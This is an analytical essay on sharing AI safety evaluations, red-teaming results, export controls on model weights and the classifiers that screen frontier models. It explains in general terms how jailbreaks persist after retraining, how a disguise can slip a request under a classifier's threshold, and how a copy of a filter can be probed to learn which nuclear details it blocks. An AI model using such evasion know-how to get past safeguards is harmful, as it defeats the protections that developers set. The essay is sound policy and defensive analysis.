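Li, Pan and colleagues, working outside government, published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, such as background science and individual components, but leave out the most hazardous details. Before the release, specialists removed questions they considered too sensitive, and the group checked the benchmark against the Commerce Department's export rules and the State Department's arms regulations.

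Anyone could now use the questions, including to make models safer. Li, Pan and colleagues trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, to forget dangerous material. Its score on the biology questions fell from about 64 percent to 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, while its general knowledge barely declined. Other researchers later restored much of the lost knowledge with a little further training, so the low score had overstated how much the model had forgotten.

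The filtering also limited what the test could measure, because a model can know the background to a dangerous experiment and still be unable to help when the experiment goes wrong. GPT-4 already answered about 82 percent of the biology questions correctly in 2024, which left little room to tell stronger models apart.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues described in 2025, measures the practical knowledge that WMDP mostly leaves out. Its 322 questions, many with images, concern problems that arise in a virology laboratory. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts. Newer models have long since replaced o3, so these results from spring 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do now.

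Götting, Medeiros and colleagues did not publish the questions, which keeps them from criminals who might learn from them. Withholding the questions also protects the test's accuracy, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, and a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the skill. However, outsiders cannot check for badly written questions or score a new model without help from someone who has the test.

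The two cases suggest that a test becomes harder to share as it becomes more informative. WMDP's makers could share it with any country because they had removed the parts that would have shown most clearly whether a model was dangerous. The virology test kept those parts, so its makers had to control who received it. UK AISI often compromises by publishing a result without the tasks behind it. In 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete unaided had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. A foreign government can use that warning but needs its own tasks to check it.

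### Red-teaming results

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The institutes treat weaknesses in AI models in much the same way. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published by OpenAI in September 2025, describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of that computer. CAISI reported the flaws privately, and OpenAI repaired them within one business day. Meanwhile, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports.

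UK AISI says publicly that it has found critical vulnerabilities and helped fix them. Institutes generally publish how they test safeguards and whether they found weaknesses, but they don't describe a specific weakness until the developer has dealt with it. They give the developer the prompts and programs that make an attack work, and may never publish them.

This routine works better for AI than for ordinary software in one respect, because when a company runs a model on its own servers, a repair reaches every user at once. The maintainers of the OCaml library needed six days to release their repair and then had to wait for other people to install it.

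In other respects, coordinated disclosure works less well for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A software repair usually fixes a specific flaw, but a jailbreak exploits something the model has learned, and further training may make the attack less reliable without ending it. A slightly different version may still succeed months later, so it is hard to know when the attack can be safely published. The same attack may also work on other companies' models. If the institute tells only one developer, the others stay exposed, but telling more developers makes a leak more likely. If a model's weights are already public, no repair can reach everyone who has them, so waiting 90 days before publishing does not help.

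A safety institute can share a red-teaming result without revealing the method if it only warns that a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports the suggestion that Britain might one day pass such warnings even to China, for example about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But China would have to take the warning on trust, and might suspect that its real purpose was to discredit a competitor's product. To persuade a sceptic, the institute would have to send some of the evidence, which an attacker could use.

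The most revealing tests that AI safety institutes run depend on developers trusting them with more access than customers get. According to The Decoder, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have answered a dangerous question. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, but developers were already choosing who could run the most revealing tests before the US government made part of the testing secret.

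### The classified benchmark of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for building the process. The NSA's director decides which models are over the threshold, after consulting other officials.

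The NSA, which largely set American encryption policy until the 1990s, therefore now judges how well commercial AI models can hack. CAISI, the American office in the international network, does not make that decision. Its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not name NIST among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about a particular model.

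The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability. The most realistic tasks would use unpatched flaws or copy systems that the government depends on, and a published version would be both an attack manual and an excellent training environment. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents developers from tuning a model to pass them.

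The objections are mostly about errors. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert in a position to notice a mistake. It recommends bringing in government-funded research centres such as MITRE, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Such a reviewer might catch mistakes like the virtual machine bugs in the network's third exercise. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that companies may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to ensure some of their staff have security clearances.

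### What became of the voluntary framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it would not say what the document contained, though the order had classified only the benchmarking. The next day, officials went through the framework with only invited companies.

People who had attended briefings disclosed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. During the 30-day review, the government would store a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The framework does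 not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether any of this was in use. Defense One (2026) wrote in August that an official's comments had not established that the programme was fully operational or that companies had started to provide models through it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

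Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider release. Both events predate the framework, so they are evidence of how the government was already behaving rather than how the framework works. But a company that saw them might hesitate to opt out.

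### Comparing results with allies

A score means little without the conditions of the test. Suppose a British and an American team test the same model on equally hard tasks, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt. The British team allows one attempt per task and reports 20 percent. The American team allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, it reports 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The two governments could then reach opposite conclusions about the model, even though its chance of success on each attempt was the same in both tests.

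In the network's open exercises, the teams could have found the cause by reading each other's settings. With a classified benchmark, only people with the right clearance can do that. Britain is better placed than most, since CEPA cites a description of the British institute's partnership with the US government as "very robust" and based on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Australia and Canada are also in that alliance, but the network's other six members, including France, Japan and South Korea, are not. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention allied governments.

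Allies also do not know whether they will get the models. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026); the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not answer. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. UK AISI has tested models before release under its own voluntary arrangements with developers. If it now counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it may have to wait until the American review is over. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the US government's preview as exclusive and earlier than anyone else's.

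Non-American developers have their own reason not to submit models. Ropes & Gray notes that giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise security concerns in the developer's home country, and that this might drive American and foreign AI industries apart. A French company, for example, may reasonably hesitate to let the NSA study its best model for a month in exchange for a score whose basis it can't see.

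The allies could partly compare their results without sharing secret tasks. If the NSA and UK AISI both ran a small set of public tasks on the same model alongside their private ones, and published the settings, each could tell whether the other's methods produced systematically higher scores. They would have to replace the public tasks regularly because models train on them, and similar scores on easy public tasks would not guarantee similar scores on the hard secret ones. The comparison would still reveal a difference as large as the one between 20 and 89 percent.

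Allies should have little difficulty comparing results on open models, since any institute with enough computing power can download the weights and run any test it likes. Comparison will be hardest for closed models, which are the only ones the American framework covers.

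## Which safety research to share with a rival, and the rule on model weights, 2025

Most governments in the institutes' network are on friendly terms, so each can assume that a partner who asks for a test wants to run it. The United States and China can't assume that about each other, but their researchers still cooperate. American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety research, as Bucknall and colleagues report. The two governments have done much less. They held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands.

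In April 2025 Bucknall and 21 co-authors set out to judge which areas of safety research rivals could work on together. They considered four risks:

- The work might advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including in harmful ways.
- It might help a rival catch up.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It might give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

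Advancing the global frontier is different from advancing a rival. Suppose an American laboratory is ten months ahead of a Chinese one. If they jointly discover a technique that saves each of them two months, the gap stays at ten months, but both reach any dangerous capability two months sooner. If the American laboratory already uses the technique and shares it with the Chinese one, the gap shrinks to eight months and the American schedule stays the same. A government that cares mainly about its lead will object more to the sharing, while someone who fears the capability itself may object more to the joint discovery.

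### Safety methods that improve the model

Some safety techniques also make a model perform better, a side effect known as a capability externality. The example that Bucknall and colleagues give is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed to make models behave as people want. A typical version has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
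2. From many such choices, a second model learns to score answers. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73 percent.
3. Training adjusts the original model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often.

If the people choosing between a model's answers reject instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse such requests. They also reject answers that are muddled or miss the point, so the model learns to be clear and to do what the user asked. A method for making models safer therefore also made them more useful, in ways customers will pay for.

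Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works with any set of values. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that it can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A developer can switch from one use to the other just by changing who chooses the preferred answers or what instructions they follow.

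Research into how models work internally can have less predictable effects. Some researchers do this work to try to show that a model is safe enough for its intended use. According to RAND, a few of their discoveries have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems. The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer, and efficiency matters most to developers with few advanced chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls. An official reviewing such research before publication would be unlikely to spot a finding that would later make models cheaper to build.

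### Sixteen ratings

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of cooperation against the four risks:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
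| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Such checks do little to improve the system, and the partners can agree to check only properties that all of them already know about. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The higher ratings reflect practical problems. Designing a check that runs on computer chips may require secret details about them, and an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works. A partner could also hide a flaw in the checking system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

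Protocols are procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for what a company should do when a model becomes too dangerous. They received the lowest risk ratings because writing them mostly means agreeing on what everyone already knows and requires no access to an AI system. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

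Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for research. Computers bought for safety experiments can train a harmful model, and a partner can tamper with shared software. A country may also have to reveal details of its existing systems to connect them to the new ones. But partners who share a computing cluster are more likely to notice if one of them misuses it.

The greatest concern about sharing evaluations is that they could expose specialist knowledge. For example, a test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon draws on what weapons experts know. Sharing elicitation techniques may help a rival get more out of its own models, and joint testing may give it access to another party's models. Bucknall and colleagues thought it unlikely that a rival could abuse that access unnoticed.

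They concluded that verification and protocols may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well, and that infrastructure and evaluations are harder to cooperate on. They did not advise rivals to avoid the harder areas.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues do not define where "moderate" begins, so another group might rate the same project one step higher or lower. The categories are also broad. Infrastructure covers both Inspect, the test software that Britain already gives away, and an international computing cluster that could train a dangerous model. Evaluations cover both a test for biased answers and a test of hacking skill. Even the protocols category includes standards for protecting model weights, where Bucknall and colleagues warn that careless cooperation could reveal weaknesses in existing security. An official deciding on a particular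 project would learn more from the reasons given for the ratings than from the ratings themselves.

They also left the benefits of sharing to later research. Protocols may be safe to share because they contain little that a rival doesn't already know, but if so, sharing them may not make the rival's models much safer.

Two techniques might reduce the risks of sharing evaluations. The first is a secure environment in which a developer supplies a model, a tester supplies the questions, and neither sees the other's input. Early trials suggest that this can keep test data private. The developer would still learn the score, so the tester would have to limit the number of runs to prevent the developer from adjusting the model until the score rose. The second is a verifiable audit, which lets outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. If Britain warned China about a dangerous model, such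 an audit might give China a reason to believe the result without seeing the attack behind it. These methods still need a lot of work, and both sides would have to trust the hardware or the mathematics.

### The lock on the warhead

People who favour sharing safety technology with a rival often cite permissive action links, the nuclear locks whose basic designs the United States gave the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A 1999 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment describes electronic locks whose codes were held only by the president and a few officers. A second precaution, the two-man rule, required two officers to act at the same time to launch a missile.

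American officials could separate the lock from the weapon because the lock controls who can set off the bomb, while the bomb's power comes from its materials and design. A lock more complicated than those early ones and built deep into a warhead would be harder to explain without describing the parts around it.

The United States was less willing to help other countries. According to the Carnegie commentary, it shared its safety secrets with only its closest European allies because it feared that helping new nuclear powers would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The commentary argues that withholding help was dangerous in countries where civilians had little control over the army. This account is hard to reconcile with the earlier disclosure to the Soviet Union, unless "secrets" means more detailed information than the basic designs.

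Another reason American officials refused Pakistan, according to RAND, was their fear that better control over launches would encourage it to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Suppose a lock halves the chance that someone uses a ready weapon without permission, but the army then keeps three times as many weapons ready. The total risk rises to one and a half times what it was (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

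Sharing the lock might make the world more dangerous because of how the recipient behaves afterwards, even if the lock reveals nothing about the bomb and passes the tests of separation, conversion and checking. RAND applies the same reasoning to AI. If China's models became more reliable, its armed forces might trust them with more important work, including work the models still could not do reliably enough.

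RAND also credits a history of contact between American and Soviet specialists with making their exchange possible. It thinks the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it.

### What to tell China

RAND's January 2025 commentary recommends talking to Chinese AI specialists early but avoiding technical details. Suitable subjects include risk management frameworks, the "red lines" at which a model's abilities should cause alarm, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing how such a system might work.

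The case against technical sharing is that the United States might strengthen a competitor whose armed forces could later use the improved systems against it. The usual reply is that China's researchers are skilled enough to make most of the same discoveries themselves. RAND accepts much of this but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is strongest for new methods that make models more capable, and much weaker for general advice on testing, because Chinese laboratories already do a good deal of it.

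Knight and Singer argued for more technical cooperation in *Foreign Affairs* in April 2026. In their essay, reproduced in QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), they point out that someone in any country can use a model to design a pathogen or attack a hospital network, so a poorly protected Chinese model endangers Americans too. They want the American and Chinese governments to share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings.

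For red-teaming, this would mean discussing how to set up experiments and how to use AI models in place of human testers, but not the tactics that work. The two countries could also compare how they run laboratory studies that measure whether a model helps people do dangerous biology. They could discuss security rules and harmless substitutes for dangerous experiments without revealing how their experts get useful answers out of a model. On safeguards, Knight and Singer would allow discussion of external tools such as content filters and limits on use, but not of methods that require access to a model's inner workings.

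In a meeting, the boundary between method and tactic would be hard to enforce. An American tester could safely explain how many people work on a red team, but if a Chinese colleague asked why the automated testers had improved so much, an honest answer might reveal the technique the Americans wanted to keep secret. The tester would have to decide on the spot what to say, probably without a lawyer or an intelligence officer who understood the question.

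Sharing content filters could also do harm, because a better filter for weapons instructions could be retrained on different examples to block political criticism. Chinese regulators have long worried most about "content security", which includes keeping models from producing politically sensitive material.

### The DeepSeek figures

Knight and Singer support their case with US government tests of R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks produced harmful responses 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American systems.

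The difference in the jailbreak results is too large to dismiss, but its practical meaning depends on details the essay omits, such as which jailbreaks the testers used and how many attempts they made. If every attempt on an American model had an independent 8 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92²⁰). The American safeguards would still stop most people who tried once or twice. The "12 times" figure for malicious instructions could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, and the model usually obeyed only if the rates were closer to the second pair.

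The figures are also old. R1-0528 was no longer DeepSeek's newest model by August 2026, when Anil Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro to look for software flaws.

American advice on safeguards could protect many users of Chinese models without doing much to stop a skilled attacker. A company that builds an assistant on a Chinese model wants it to ignore malicious instructions, so it has good reason to keep the safeguards on. Knight and Singer are particularly worried about such assistants because they can browse the web and search databases with little supervision. A criminal who downloads the weights, however, can try to train the safeguards away.

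It is also unclear how much China still needs to learn. Knight and Singer say that it lacks the United States' technical capacity to measure catastrophic risks. But they also report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models across seven risk areas in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. That September, Chinese authorities published a framework in which they warned that open models make it easier for misuse to spread. A laboratory that can already run such tests would gain less from general advice, so sharing that advice would give a rival less help.

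Their example of successful cooperation is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him and later tightened its rules, which now largely match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. This is good evidence that rivals can come to share standards, but it fits RAND's proposal better than Knight and Singer's, because nobody had to give China a sensitive laboratory method for this to happen.

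Who takes part may matter as much as which subjects are discussed. Knight and Singer say the May 2024 dialogue failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who were more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. They suggest involving researchers who are close to government but outside it, and having Britain, whose institute has its own expertise, talk to each side.

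### A control on closed weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS tried to restrict the models themselves through the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and also added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The "E" means BIS classified weights as know-how rather than software.

The entry covered closed-weight models if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that number. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20% over the limit.

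Like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, the rule on model weights controlled an item by a clear number, but that number was harder to check. The number of training operations depends on how many weights a model has and how much text it was trained on. Anyone who has the weights can count them, but officials would mostly have to ask the developer how much text it had used. The limit was also based on the amount of computation rather than on how dangerous the model was. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, so a model below the limit could be better at hacking than one above it.

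BIS extended the control to some weights produced abroad. It used a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign items made with American technology. It also gave cloud companies a new warning sign. According to the regulatory text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the warning concerns computing services that help train a controlled model for certain foreign-headquartered customers. For example, a foreign company's American subsidiary might rent servers in Virginia and train a model there. Nothing crosses a border until someone copies the finished weights to the parent company, and the cloud provider may be the only outsider able to notice.

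The abstract in the Federal Register limits the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Leaving out open weights fits the general principle that BIS's rules don't cover published information. It also makes practical sense, because a licence requirement can't recall weights already posted online.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open model. If the leading open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, while one that took 5 × 10²⁶ would need a licence. If someone then released an open model that took 6 × 10²⁶, both closed models would be exempt. A developer unsure whether its model was controlled could classify the model itself, relying on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and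 the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

Under this floating limit, American companies did not need a licence to export a model if customers could download a comparable one for free. But the limit also let the least cautious publisher determine how strong the control was. If models published in China counted, a Chinese company could loosen an American export control by posting its model's weights.

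As with a safety test, the rule covered weights that a developer sent privately to one trusted institute abroad, but not weights that the developer published. The developer could avoid sending or publishing the weights by letting the institute use the model remotely, though the institute could then run fewer kinds of tests.

### Still in the regulations, but not in force in practice

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department promised to formally repeal and replace the rule.

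A year later the department had not repealed the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. In the web version of its press release, the department said that it had "announced" the repeal, but in the PDF it said that it had "initiated" the repeal. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

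GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but it concluded that the department's announced refusal to enforce the existing rule was itself a rule. The department had told its staff to ignore the existing rule for everyone, without proposing a draft or asking for comments, and this changed what companies had to do. Under the Congressional Review Act, the department therefore had to submit the announcement to both houses of Congress, which can use special procedures to reject it.

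Exporters faced a written control on model weights that officials had publicly promised not to enforce. Daniel Bernstein was in a similar position in 2003, when a judge dismissed his case partly because officials had given assurances about how they would treat researchers. Exporters can rely on such a promise while the government keeps it, but officials can withdraw a promise made in a press release more easily than they can withdraw a regulation.

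BIS removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, in a rule that mainly dealt with Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The control had been in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS had never enforced it, so its history provides no evidence of whether a licence requirement could have kept a closed model's weights from a rival.

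## Classifiers and tiered access to models, 2025 to June 2026

Even without an enforced export control on model weights, companies had commercial reasons to keep their most capable models on servers they controlled. This let them judge every request and every user, whereas an export official can usually only approve or refuse a whole product. Companies used classifiers to screen requests and tiered access to set what different users could do.

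### How a classifier decides

A classifier works like a control by purpose. It estimates from a conversation what the user is trying to do. In an account of the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Someone who runs an online shop might make one request of each kind:

1. *Find out why my login page rejects correct passwords.* This is benign, and Anthropic wants the model to answer.
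2. *Check the page for a common flaw that other AI models could also find.* This is "low-risk dual use". Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but blocks a large fraction of them.
3. *Write a working exploit for the flaw.* This is "high-risk dual use", and Fable 5 should not do it, although penetration testers do it every day.
4. *Write ransomware.* Anthropic prohibits this.

The third request is the hardest to judge because, as Anthropic explains, a legitimate test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier can't determine either. A contract pasted in by the shop's owner wouldn't prove that the test is permitted, since a criminal could invent one. Anthropic therefore decided to block such requests until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew to be legitimate.

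Fable 5 is allowed to look for flaws that other widely available models could find, but not for flaws that only it could find. Like the floating limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, this restriction loosens whenever somebody releases a better model. It is also awkward to apply, because the difficulty of finding a flaw is hard to judge before anyone has found it.

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 for harmful cybersecurity uses in two stages, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). A probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this system on examples of forbidden exchanges, some altered to resemble jailbreaks, and on attacks generated by its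 automated red-teamers. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

Some attacks become recognisable only when their steps are considered together. In one benchmark, a model tries to build exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so a user might get some help before the block.

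Anthropic also blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones usually score above 70. If Anthropic blocks everything from 70 up, an attacker whose request scores 80 can get through with a disguise that lowers the score by 15 points. If it blocks everything from 50 up, the disguised request still scores 65 and fails, but honest users whose requests score between 50 and 70 are blocked too. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

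### A million requests

How many honest users a classifier stops depends mostly on how rare attackers are. Suppose a company receives a million requests, each from a different user, and 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 99 percent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

- Of the 100 malicious users, it stops 100 × 0.99 = 99 and misses one.
- Of the 999,900 harmless users, it stops 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999.

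The classifier correctly identifies 99 percent of attackers and 99 percent of honest users. It still stops 101 honest users for every attacker, 10,098 people in total.

A larger safety margin stops more harmless users for each attacker caught. Suppose it raises detection to 99.9 percent and false alarms to 5 percent. The company now stops 49,995 harmless users, about 40,000 more than before, and catches on average 0.9 more attackers. That may be worth it if one attacker could shut down a hospital, especially if the harmless users still get an answer from a weaker model, but it is not worth it if the attacker could get the same help from a free model.

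At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This is not a false-alarm rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocked ones were presumably malicious. The figure also doesn't show how much the effect varied between users. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely get an answer from Fable 5, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers.

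The company can't simply close the accounts that its classifier flags most often. A professional penetration tester makes suspicious requests all day.

### Turning nuclear secrets into a filter

A classifier for nuclear weapons has a further problem, because the people who know best what to block are not allowed to explain it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, and with government laboratories. They developed it in four steps:

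1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's models in a secure environment.
2. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked them, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

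Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to give the government its users' conversations, and NNSA did not have to reveal classified information. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous, so a set of 300 would have included about 80 harmless prompts. That is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations has a 45 percent chance of flagging none of 80 (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45), and the same classifier would stop 9,999 honest users in the example above.

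The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

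Anthropic planned to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters in partnership with NNSA. The procedure contains nothing secret and could be shared with any country. But following it also requires the list of indicators and someone qualified to check the results. If both have to come from NNSA, an American weapons agency decides who gets a good nuclear filter. France or China could ask its own weapons specialists to write a list, but most countries have no such specialists.

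### What a shared classifier would give away

NNSA met the separation condition by writing a list that was useful without the secrets behind it. The classifier might still fail the conversion condition, because someone with a copy could use its decisions to learn which technical details specialists consider important. They could submit a paragraph that passes, change one detail, and see whether the new version is blocked. With their own copy, they could repeat this millions of times without anybody noticing.

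How much an attacker could learn from a copy of a classifier depends on how precise it is. A filter that blocks every mention of uranium reveals nothing, but it also blocks physics students. To let the students through and still stop a bomb-maker, a filter has to respond to the details that distinguish their requests, which are what the attacker wants to know. Owners therefore have to choose more carefully who gets a copy as a filter becomes more useful to defenders.

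Someone can try the same experiment on a classifier that runs on the company's servers, but the company sees a stream of nearly identical prompts and can close the account. This protection is limited. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February 2026 UK AISI developed a strong attack that needs only a system's outward responses.

Fable 5's filter includes a probe that reads one particular model's activations, so the probe doesn't work on any other model. To protect Opus 4.8 in a similar way, Anthropic had to train a new probe on the same data. A foreign developer would therefore need that data, which consists of harmful exchanges and attacks that appear to have succeeded. The second-stage classifier is a separate model and should be easier to share.

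Sharing a classifier also doesn't make a model with open weights safe. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards around them. If Anthropic published the weights together with the classifiers, anyone who downloaded both, including a criminal, could run the model without the classifiers. A foreign company that wants to protect its customers could still use the classifiers, because it controls the server and has no reason to switch them off.

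### One model with different safeguards

Since a classifier can't identify the user, Anthropic also controlled access according to who the user was. It had already done this on a small scale in 2025, when it exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure.

In June 2026 Anthropic used the same kind of control to separate users of Fable 5 from users of Mythos 5, which it gave to Project Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic can also lift safeguards by subject. It planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

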